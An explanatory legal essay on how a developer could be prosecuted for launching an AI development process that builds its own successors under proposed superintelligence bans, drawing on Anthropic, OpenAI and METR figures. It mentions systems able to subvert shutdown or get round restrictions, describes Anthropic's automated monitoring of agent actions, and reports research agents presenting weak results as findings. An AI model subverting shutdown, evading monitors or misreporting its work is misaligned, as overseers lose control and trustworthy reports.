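# Criminal Liability for Launching AI Systems That Complete Their Own Development

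## What crime would a developer who launches the process be charged with?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed making it a crime to develop it. Drafters of bans on other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could assume that humans would do the forbidden work, but that assumption may not hold for AI. Companies already hand a growing part of AI research to their own systems, although people still set the priorities and judge the results, as the UK government's AI Security Institute observed in *Technical primer* (2026). If AI took over those tasks too, a company could start a cycle in which AI systems design, train and test their successors without further human action. Such a cycle is a launched development process. Recursive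 self-improvement is a broader term for any case in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable ones.

Suppose a law forbids developing superintelligence, and a developer launches a development process that may produce one some months later. The developer does all of their own work before the launch. Machines then do the designing, training and testing that produce the forbidden system. A prosecutor has to identify which part of this sequence is the crime.

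The developer could be charged with developing superintelligence, on the view that launching the process already counts as developing it. The developer would then be guilty from the day of the launch, whatever happened next. A more cautious prosecutor might charge an attempt and compare the developer to someone who sets a time bomb and walks away, where the full crime occurs only if the bomb goes off. The defence would argue that the law has no category for the case, because the developer did not develop the forbidden system and the AI systems that did cannot commit crimes, which leaves nobody to convict. Much depends on the exact verbs in the statute and on a few concepts that criminal lawyers use to analyse an offence.

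### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most crimes have an act element (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*). The act element consists of the conduct, the circumstances and sometimes the consequence that the statute describes. The mental element is the state of mind that the accused must have had. The two must coincide, so a driver who kills an enemy by accident and is glad about it afterward has not committed murder. This matters for a launched process because the developer may have changed jobs or had a change of heart by the time a superintelligence appears, so the prosecution will want to focus on the developer's state of mind at the launch.

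An offence of "developing" superintelligence could be a conduct offence or a result offence, and drafters do not always make clear which kind they have written. A conduct offence is complete once the accused has done the forbidden act, whatever follows. A witness who lies on oath, for example, commits perjury even if the jury believes none of it. For a result offence such as murder, the prosecution must also prove that the accused caused a particular result, in this case a death. The verb "develop" is ambiguous because it can mean either the activity or the achievement. A chemist can spend ten years developing a drug and never have developed one. If the offence covers the activity, a developer could commit it without any superintelligence ever existing, whereas an offence that covers only the achievement would be a result offence.

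The law also has to settle whether the developer would be a perpetrator or an accomplice. The perpetrator satisfies the act element of the crime with the required state of mind. An accomplice helps or encourages the perpetrator and shares in the guilt. There can be no accomplice without a perpetrator, or at least somebody who commits the wrongful act. No court treats an AI system as capable of crime, so the system commits no offence for the developer to assist, and the developer can be liable only as a perpetrator. Courts have long used the doctrine of innocent agency for people who act through others. An innocent agent carries out the conduct of a crime without being guilty of it, and the law attributes the agent's acts to the person who used the agent. It is disputed whether a machine can be an innocent agent.

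Someone who tries to commit an offence and fails may be guilty of attempt, which is a crime in its own right. Mere preparation is not enough, and legal systems draw the line between preparation and attempt in different places. A gunman who has fired and missed has made a complete attempt, because he has done the last act he believed necessary, while one who is still taking aim has made an incomplete attempt. A launch looks like a complete attempt, since by design the developer has nothing left to do. US federal law has no general attempt provision, so an attempt to commit a federal crime is punishable only where Congress has said so for that crime. A federal ban on superintelligence would therefore need to cover attempts explicitly.

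The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states drew on, has the clearest vocabulary for the mental element. A person acts with purpose towards a result when his conscious object is to bring it about. He acts with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow. In the standard example, a man who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on it may not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they will. A person acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and does so in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. Because the risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial, a surgeon may knowingly take a large risk with a patient's life without being reckless.

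A developer who was only reckless may be hard to charge with attempt. Under the Model Penal Code, attempting a result offence requires aiming at the result or believing that it will follow, even if recklessness is enough for the completed offence. A developer who thinks superintelligence is possible but unlikely might therefore be guilty of the completed offence if it arrives, but of no offence if it does not.

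### Is there any such law?

No statute now in force appears to ban superintelligence. The evidence is indirect but consistent. When Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his plan for a ban on 3 September 2026, Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described him as the first prominent American politician to call for one outright. In the UK, a private member's bill, which an individual member introduces without government backing, would ban systems able to seriously damage national security by disabling or bypassing human authorities. It provides for new criminal offences that could carry large fines or imprisonment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI, a campaign group, has drafted a similar UK bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer; its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence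 and restrict its precursors. Scher (2025) proposed a detailed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist.

A prosecutor today would have to charge a launch under the general criminal law. Manslaughter or unauthorised access to computers would fit only if the process had caused some particular damage. Many US states also punish reckless endangerment, which requires no injury, but the prosecution must still prove that the accused put somebody in danger of death or serious harm. That would be hard to prove about an experiment still running inside a data centre. None of these offences is defined by how capable the system is.

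### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The US proposal (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) is the most useful for thinking about a launch because its text explicitly covers the automation of AI research. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on 23 September 2026. The sponsors had issued a summary on 3 September, when Sanders's office still described the legislation as "forthcoming". The wording changed between the two dates in ways that affect what a prosecutor could do.

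*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of the bill, defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or one that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. Under the bill as introduced, the system must exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan's (2026) account of the text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system also qualifies, whatever its general abilities, if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release on introduction, which the Orlando Advocate carried as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions overthrowing the federal government as one way of doing so.

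A system that matched competent professionals in many fields would have met the early definition but could well fall short of the later one. The phrase about easy modification matters more for a launched process. If the statute had included that phrase, a prosecutor could have argued that a system already on course to rebuild itself into a superintelligence counts as one, and that the developer therefore broke the law on the day of the launch. That argument could have failed, because months of automated research are hardly an easy modification. The sponsors' account of the introduced bill does not include the phrase.

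The introduced bill instead forbids a second class of systems, which Del Schlangen describes in a critical opinion article for the magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six, any one of which is enough to make a system illegal. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Casar's statement on introduction also included the capacity to develop biochemical weapons among the abilities that the bill would halt immediately, and the press release mentions removing a system's ability to subvert shutdown commands. However, a court would go by the list in the bill rather than by press statements.

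The two bans also use different verbs. According to the sponsors' release, the ban on superintelligence covers developing or deploying it. Reason reports a longer list for systems with a precursor characteristic, which no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy, whether inside the company or to the public. The difference may have little practical effect, because a superintelligence would surely be able to automate AI research and so would fall under the longer list anyway. Neither list includes "launch", "start" or "cause to be developed", so a prosecutor would have to show that launching the process counts as developing, or that running it on the company's own machines counts as internal deployment.

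Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). By Reason's count, the term appears only once in the bill, without a definition, so the ban on it depends on the precursor clause. Separately, the bill would pause all development of advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

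According to the press release, the penalties apply to "any person or entity that attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, a common name for forced dissolution. The Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) qualifies the 20-year term with "in some cases". The sponsors describe attempts as punishable, a provision federal law would otherwise lack. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason, so a developer could not escape them simply by saying that superintelligence was never the aim.

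The bill is not law and its prospects are poor. Republicans controlled both chambers when the sponsors introduced it, and the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass. The day before they introduced it, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". In an interview released on 11 November, Casar talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress, which suggests that he does not expect the full version to pass soon. If Congress does not pass the bill by the end of its two-year term on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

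### A hypothetical case

The following hypothetical case applies the legal concepts to one set of facts to show where they differ. It assumes that a ban on developing superintelligence is in force. All of its dates, durations and probabilities are invented and are not forecasts.

On 1 March the research director of an AI company gives the command that starts a launched development process, which needs no further human act. The director expects the process to run for 6 to 12 months and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will produce a superintelligence. Until 1 June the company has a stop control, a working means for humans to halt the process. After that date nobody can halt it. The case does not specify whether the director hopes for a superintelligence or would be content with something less.

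The story then has three possible endings. In ending A, police halt the process on 1 May, while the stop control still works. In ending B, nobody intervenes, and on 1 September one of the successor systems crosses the statutory line. In ending C, the process stalls, and no system reaches the line.

| Ending | If "develop" names an activity | If "develop" names an achievement |
|---|---|---|
| A: police halt the process on 1 May | Completed crime, despite the police action | Attempt at most |
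| B: a system crosses the line on 1 September | Completed crime, well before September | Completed crime on 1 September, provided that the law attributes the systems' work to the director |
| C: the process stalls | Completed crime, although no superintelligence ever exists | Attempt at most |

The director does the same thing on 1 March, with the same beliefs, in every ending. The main attraction of treating the offence as one of conduct is that guilt does not depend on what happens afterwards. The drawback is that the director is guilty of developing a superintelligence even where, on the director's own estimate, there will probably never be one. If the offence is one of result, its name fits the facts better, but liability in endings A and C then depends on the law of attempt. Expecting a 30% chance of the result falls well short of believing that it will follow, so the prosecution would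 need evidence that the director was trying to bring about a superintelligence.

The claim that the law has no category could defeat the attempt charge as well as the prosecution in ending B, where a superintelligence exists and the defence says that other systems built it. To attempt a crime is to try to commit it oneself. If a court held that only someone who does the designing and training can "develop" a system, then the director, who never planned to do either after 1 March, was not trying to commit the offence and would go free in all three endings.

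The prosecution would have an easier case under the bill as introduced. The process cannot run without systems that can automate AI research, and that ability is the first precursor characteristic on the bill's list. The company possessed such systems before 1 March and deployed them internally on that day. A charge for possessing or deploying them does not depend on whether a superintelligence appears, and by the sponsors' description of the penalties, it carries the same 20-year maximum. Police could bring it in ending A without having to argue attempt. But the charge exists only because of the precursor clause. If Congress banned only the development or deployment of superintelligence, the prosecutor would have to base the case on the launch alone.

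## How much AI development already runs without further human acts?

In the hypothetical case, the director gives one command on 1 March and nobody has to do anything afterwards. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how far they have automated their own research, and neither claims it can work this way today. AI systems write most of Anthropic's code and run many of its experiments, but people still step in at several points between one model and the next. Where people step in matters more to a court than how much of the work machines do. If the process cannot continue past June without somebody's decision, the launch in March was not the last human act, even if machines did 99% of the work.

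### One development cycle, step by step

A development cycle starts with a choice of what to try and ends when a new model is ready to work on the next cycle. The table divides the cycle into six steps and draws mainly on *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its Claude models.

| Step | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Propose experiments and next steps within a project | Pick the problem and decide what would count as solving it |
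| Writing code | Write most of it and check it for bugs | Set the goal, direct the work and review the result |
| Allocating compute | Spend a budget | Set the budget |
| Training | Write, speed up and debug training code | Decide on large training runs and oversee them |
| Evaluating | Run tests and grade many of the results | Decide which results to trust |
| Approving the successor | Supply test results | Decide whether to put the new model to work |

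The entries on budgets, large training runs and approval are partly inferred from Anthropic's later statement that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the company's AI research that it has measured.

Automation has gone furthest in coding. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for defects before it is merged. Anthropic expects that people will eventually stop writing code and only review it, and warns that their reviews could then become the bottleneck.

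In research, AI systems do best when a person has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a safety research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring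 rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

There is less evidence about judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a session off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, the figures are useful for comparing models but cannot show that any of them has better judgement than a researcher.

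### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

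By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, at which the AI needs only a general prompt to do most of a task under human supervision, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Nothing that Anthropic measured reached AL5. The zero at AL5 is the relevant figure for the hypothetical case, because the share at AL4 could rise to 100% with people still prompting and supervising every task. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own model, and a share of tasks does not show which tasks are indispensable, such as a monthly management decision that may hold up the whole cycle.

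METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has provided the closest thing to an outside check. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks that using AI in research probably explains most of the speedup.

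The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at up to 12 times in informal polls, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

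A company could double its pace of AI development while people approved every step, so faster development does not imply more autonomy. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

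The difference between speed and autonomy would matter less under the Sanders and Casar bill, whose first precursor characteristic covers systems that could "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A prosecutor could argue that a system that doubles a company's pace greatly accelerates research, even if people approved each step.

OpenAI's evidence is about single tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how AI is driving the company's own research and reports that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Yet more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range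 still needed human intervention, which might be anything from answering a small question to rescuing the project. That figure excludes failed tasks. The other successful tasks ran without human intervention once they had started. They resemble the hypothetical launch on a very small scale, except that people defined each task beforehand and decided afterwards what to do with the result.

### Could AI systems take over the human steps?

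*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the steps that people still perform. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for computing, and full access to the web, but they could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

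The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They started with hypotheses much like the original authors', but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. Automated reviews repeatedly found the work inadequate, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their model credit unspent, which is a bad sign for letting such systems allocate a company's computing power.

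Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result is probably not due to the choice of model and software. Stronger models may still do better, and Anthropic finished training several unreleased ones between July and October.

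A launched process might not need the skills that these agents lacked. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A process aimed at a fixed score might get a long way like this, as the agents in the safety project did. Kirgis and colleagues object that an agent cannot work out which hypotheses to consider or when to start over just by optimising a metric. The disagreement matters for the hypothetical case because a developer can write the score into the launch command. If a fixed score is enough to reach superintelligence, development could continue without people well before AI systems become good researchers in the ordinary sense. The evidence does not settle whether it is enough, but the safety project's failure to transfer cleanly to full-scale models is a reason for doubt.

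### What a court would look for

If a company launched such a process with current systems and staff left it alone, it would probably stall, as in ending C. If staff kept it moving, the launch would be one human act among many. For example, the director might start the process on 1 March, a colleague might approve a larger training run on 1 May, and a committee might clear the new model for research work on 1 July. The launch could still be the last thing the director personally had to do, which is what matters in the law of attempt. But the comparison with a time bomb would be much weaker, because a time bomb needs no further human acts once it is set.

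Some kinds of human involvement would not help the defence in this way. A process may stop until somebody approves the next step, or it may continue unless somebody objects. In the second case, supervisors can halt the process but do not have to act for it to continue, so the launch may well be the last human act it requires. A court cannot tell from an AL4 rating which arrangement a company uses.

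Anthropic seems to let most individual agent actions proceed unless an automated check blocks them. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it is carried out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Human approval, where it exists, must therefore apply mainly to larger units such as projects, training runs and new models.

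A prosecutor would learn more from the company's approval logs and permission settings than from any published percentage. These records would show whether the process ever had to wait for a person, and whether that person made a real decision. Outside tests may become less useful as evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

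### When might the remaining human acts disappear?

For the hypothetical case to become real, AI systems would need the ability to choose what to investigate, judge whether the results are sound and recognise dead ends, well enough to keep making progress for months. A company would also have to permit the process to use its computing power, start large training runs and put each successor to work without asking anyone. It could give that permission today, for example by instructing the process to start the next round with any model that scores above a set threshold. The human decision to start later rounds would then be made on the day of the launch.

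Forecasts of when AI systems will be able to complete their own development vary, and some are closer to targets than predictions. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic expects that, if current trends hold, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. It gives no date for a system that builds its own successor and says this is not inevitable. In one of the futures it describes, AI development becomes substantially automated but people still set directions and judge results, so the hypothetical case of development without further human acts would not arise.

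The earliest dates come from extending recent trends. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The index behind these extrapolations is new, and moving from AL4 to AL5 may be much harder than reaching AL4, because it means removing the human instead of reducing the human's work. The investor Ben Horowitz is more sceptical and said in October that four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

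METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this. At least one well-informed forecaster, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, recently underestimated the pace of progress. thezvi notes that he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A launch that needs no further human act therefore seems possible in late 2027 or 2028, though that would be early.

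These dates also depend on the companies' choices. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Such rules could require a person to approve each successor even after AI systems no longer needed human help.

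## Is the AI system an innocent agent or only a tool?

In ending B of the hypothetical case, AI systems do all the designing, training and testing after 1 March, and on 1 September one of the successors crosses the statutory line. To convict the director of developing it, a prosecutor has to connect the systems' work to the director. The prosecutor could call the systems innocent agents, whose acts the law treats as the director's own. Or the prosecutor could call them tools, which perform no acts in the legal sense, so the only conduct in the case would be the director's. Either description would be enough in a poisoning case. "Developing" is harder, because it may be an offence that a person can commit only by doing the work themselves.

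### Two English cases

The standard example of innocent agency is *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave laudanum, an opium preparation, to the nurse the baby lived with and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and put it away. The nurse's five-year-old son later found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The jury convicted the mother of murder. In *Innocent agency*, part of its guide to the federal criminal code, Australia's Attorney-General's Department explains the result by attributing the innocent child's act to the mother.

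The mother meant the nurse to give the dose and had not thought of the boy, but this did not help her. The director likewise cannot know which successor system will cross the line, or by what method. *Michael* suggests that such ignorance is no defence if the accused intended the outcome.

*R v Cogan and Leak* (1976) extended the idea much further. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife. Leak knew she did not consent, but Cogan believed she did. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction for rape because of that belief, and upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting. It added that the prosecution could have charged Leak as the perpetrator, acting through Cogan. English law at the time presumed that a wife consented to intercourse with her husband, so Leak could not have committed the offence by his own physical act. The court thought the presumption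 did not apply when a husband procured another man to have intercourse with her.

### Does the doctrine stretch the law?

Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, agrees that Leak and the mother in *Michael* were guilty, but argues that the doctrine was not needed to convict the mother and should not have been used to convict Leak. Murder is a result offence, and the mother acted with intent to kill and caused a death. The boy's act was one of the consequences of hers, so nobody has to pretend that she gave the dose herself. Rape is a conduct offence, so to charge Leak as the perpetrator, the prosecution would have had to allege that he had intercourse with his wife without her consent. He had not done so, and it would not have been a crime at the time.

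The objection rests on the principle of legality, under which the state may punish people only for conduct that clearly falls within an existing offence. A court breaches it by convicting someone of one offence because they did something else equally bad. Alldridge thinks courts are most tempted to do this when the accused is obviously guilty of something and there is nobody else to convict. Courts developed the doctrine of innocent agency in such cases. At common law, a court could convict an accessory only if there was a perpetrator it could also have convicted, so the judges in the early cases had to either call the instigator the perpetrator or let the instigator go. A court trying the director would face much the same choice.

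Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, replied that the doctrine makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory to something that was no crime. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, answered that although English procedure allows prosecutors to charge an accessory as a perpetrator, somebody must still have committed the crime.

Alldridge would convict Leak as an accessory to rape, on the ground that Cogan's act was wrongful even though his mistake excused him. This reasoning works for excused humans but probably not for machines. The precursor ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, for example, applies to persons. An AI system cannot break such a rule, so it commits no wrongful act for the director to assist. If Alldridge is right about innocent agency and "developing" is a conduct offence, the director is guilty only if the launch itself amounts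 to developing.

Innocent agency also makes it harder to match the guilty mind with the guilty act. Alldridge's example is Fagin in *Oliver Twist*, who sends out boys too young for criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs. If the law treats a boy's theft as Fagin's own, Fagin may be asleep when he commits it. The law could look instead at Fagin's state of mind when he sent the boy out, but Alldridge points out that this is how it judges an accessory. The same difficulty arises if a training run in July counts as the director's conduct in July. If the system is only a tool, the director's conduct is the launch on 1 March, and the law looks at the director's state of mind on that date.

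### Must the intermediary be a person?

Most criminal codes include some form of innocent agency, and differences in their wording affect how they apply to machines. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code and section 25 of the German Criminal Code are general rules that apply across offences. Section 2(b) of Title 18 of the US Code applies to federal offences, so it would apply to a federal ban on superintelligence. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers only that court's crimes, such as genocide, but is a useful comparison.

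| Provision | Key words | Must the intermediary be a person? | Must it be innocent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code 2.06(2)(a) | causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act | Yes | Yes, or at least not responsible |
| 18 U.S.C. 2(b) | "willfully causes an act to be done" | The text does not require it | No |
| German Criminal Code 25(1) | commits the offence "through another" | Yes, on the natural reading | The text is silent |
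| Rome Statute 25(3)(a) | "through another person" | Yes | No |
| Australian Criminal Code 11.3 | "procures conduct of another person" | Yes | No |

The Model Penal Code defines "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations, but an AI system is none of these. The German phrase *durch einen anderen* grammatically refers to a person, because "through something else" would be *durch etwas anderes*. Only the federal provision leaves open who or what does the act. Its test is whether the act would be an offence if the accused "or another" had directly performed it. A prosecutor could argue that the director caused the design and training of a superintelligence, which would have been an offence if the director had done that work personally.

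Recklessness is enough for the bill's criminal penalties, but section 2(b) requires the accused to have acted willfully. A prosecutor who needed section 2(b) to connect the director to the systems' work would therefore have to prove willfulness rather than just recklessness.

The word "person" is less of an obstacle if the AI system is the director's instrument. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, takes this view of the Rome Statute. Some scholars would treat an autonomous weapon as an innocent agent, and they can point out that the statute applies whether or not the other person is criminally responsible. Coco objects that an AI system is an actual instrument, not a person used like one. In his example, a specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes civilians is a direct perpetrator, just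 as if he had pulled a trigger. Coco adds that the label makes little difference, since the human counts as a perpetrator either way.

American common law reaches the same result without requiring the instrument to be a person. *Accomplice Liability*, a chapter of a US criminal law textbook, describes an "innocent-instrumentality rule" that covers animals and other non-human agents. Its example is a man who trains his dog to fetch the neighbour's newspaper every morning and keeps it. The man is the thief, and the dog is no more a perpetrator than a gun would be in a murder. The dog is still an instrument even though it finds the newspaper and chooses its own route across the lawn. An AI system's ability to plan is therefore not enough to stop it from counting as a tool, although its choices raise a separate question about causation.

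### Hallevy's three models

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy made the best-known attempt to fit AI into these categories. Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes Hallevy's three models of liability. Under perpetration-through-another, a human uses an AI system as a sophisticated tool to commit an offence, and the law treats the system as an innocent agent whose conduct counts as that of its programmer or user. Under direct liability, the system is itself guilty of an offence that it decides to commit based on its own experience or calculations. The natural-probable-consequence model mainly covers cases where a human plans one offence and sets a system to work on it, but the system commits a different or more serious one.

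Perpetration-through-another fits a director who launches the process to get a superintelligence, but not one who hopes for something less. The natural-probable-consequence model would cover the second director only if the lesser aim was itself criminal. Under the Sanders and Casar bill it usually would be, because the bill also bans systems that can automate AI research. Under a law that banned only superintelligence, the director would have planned no offence from which the more serious one could follow. The Model Penal Code has no natural-probable-consequence rule, so prosecutors in states that follow the Code could not rely on this model anyway.

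A launched process also has features of two of Hallevy's models. The system is a tool for the director's purpose, but it makes each design decision from its own accumulated experience, as in Hallevy's description of direct liability. Giannini shows how the models might combine when one AI system programs another. System X programs system Y to break into a computer, and Y then uses the access to commit identity fraud, which X had not planned. Under Hallevy's theory, X is liable for the fraud as a probable consequence, and Y is directly liable. The chain resembles successive generations in a launched process, but the example depends on both systems being capable of crime and does not help a prosecutor build a case against the human who started the chain.

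Other scholars have also criticized the models. Ying Hu shares Hallevy's general aim and wants a criminal code for robots, but Giannini reports her objection that he never explains which robots he means or why criminal law is the right way to deal with them. D. J. J. Kim argues that tracing each line of code to an individual programmer would be a monumental task, and that Hallevy overlooks hardware manufacturers. Kim's first point matters less in the hypothetical case, where one identifiable person gave one command, than it would if the prosecution had to blame somebody for a particular flaw in the code.

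Hallevy's account of the act element is more problematic because it counts any outward performance by a machine as an act. Criminal lawyers generally require conduct to express the actor's will, so a person who strikes somebody during a seizure has not acted. Giannini notes that Hallevy's view is far from the dominant one. On the orthodox view, an AI system has no conduct, so there is nothing to attribute to the director through innocent agency. The tool view avoids this problem because the only act it requires is the launch.

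### What if the AI system is guilty too?

Hallevy also thinks that AI systems can satisfy the mental element. In his account, a system is aware of a situation if it takes in data and forms a general picture of it, and a court can presume that the system intended a result if it foresaw that the result was very likely and went ahead. If a court accepted this, the successor systems might be guilty of developing superintelligence, and the director could argue that they were offenders in their own right and not innocent agents.

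The argument is unlikely to succeed under current law. According to Coco, the dominant view in international law is that AI cannot be criminally responsible, largely because it lacks the conscious awareness that intent and recklessness require. He also doubts that punishing an AI system would mean anything, but that question is more for legislators than for the court trying the director.

The director would gain little even if the argument succeeded. A guilty AI system would be a perpetrator, and the director could be its accomplice. The Model Penal Code generally requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. A director who would have been content with a weaker system might escape liability for lack of that purpose, but one who wanted a superintelligence would not. The Rome Statute and the Australian code do not require the intermediary to be innocent.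 The Attorney-General's Department explains that prosecutors need not prove the agent's innocence under section 11.3, only that the accused procured the agent's conduct. Both texts do require the intermediary to be a person, but a legal system that convicted AI systems would presumably also treat them as persons.

A finding that the system was guilty only of something less serious, such as negligence, would not help the director either. In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords held that an instigator who intended a death can be guilty of murder even if the killer is guilty only of manslaughter. Alldridge criticises the reasoning in *Howe* but accepts that an instigator may deserve the more serious conviction.

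### When AI systems hire people

An AI system may also involve people its developer has never met. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines AI agents that hire workers through online labour platforms. One site, RentAHuman, is designed for this and lists jobs such as taking photographs and attending meetings, although Krook notes that it is unclear how the site operates and that some users call it a scam. An agent can break a crime into tasks that look harmless on their own. A person it hires to rent a van, who does not know the van will be used in a bank robbery, is an innocent agent in the ordinary sense.

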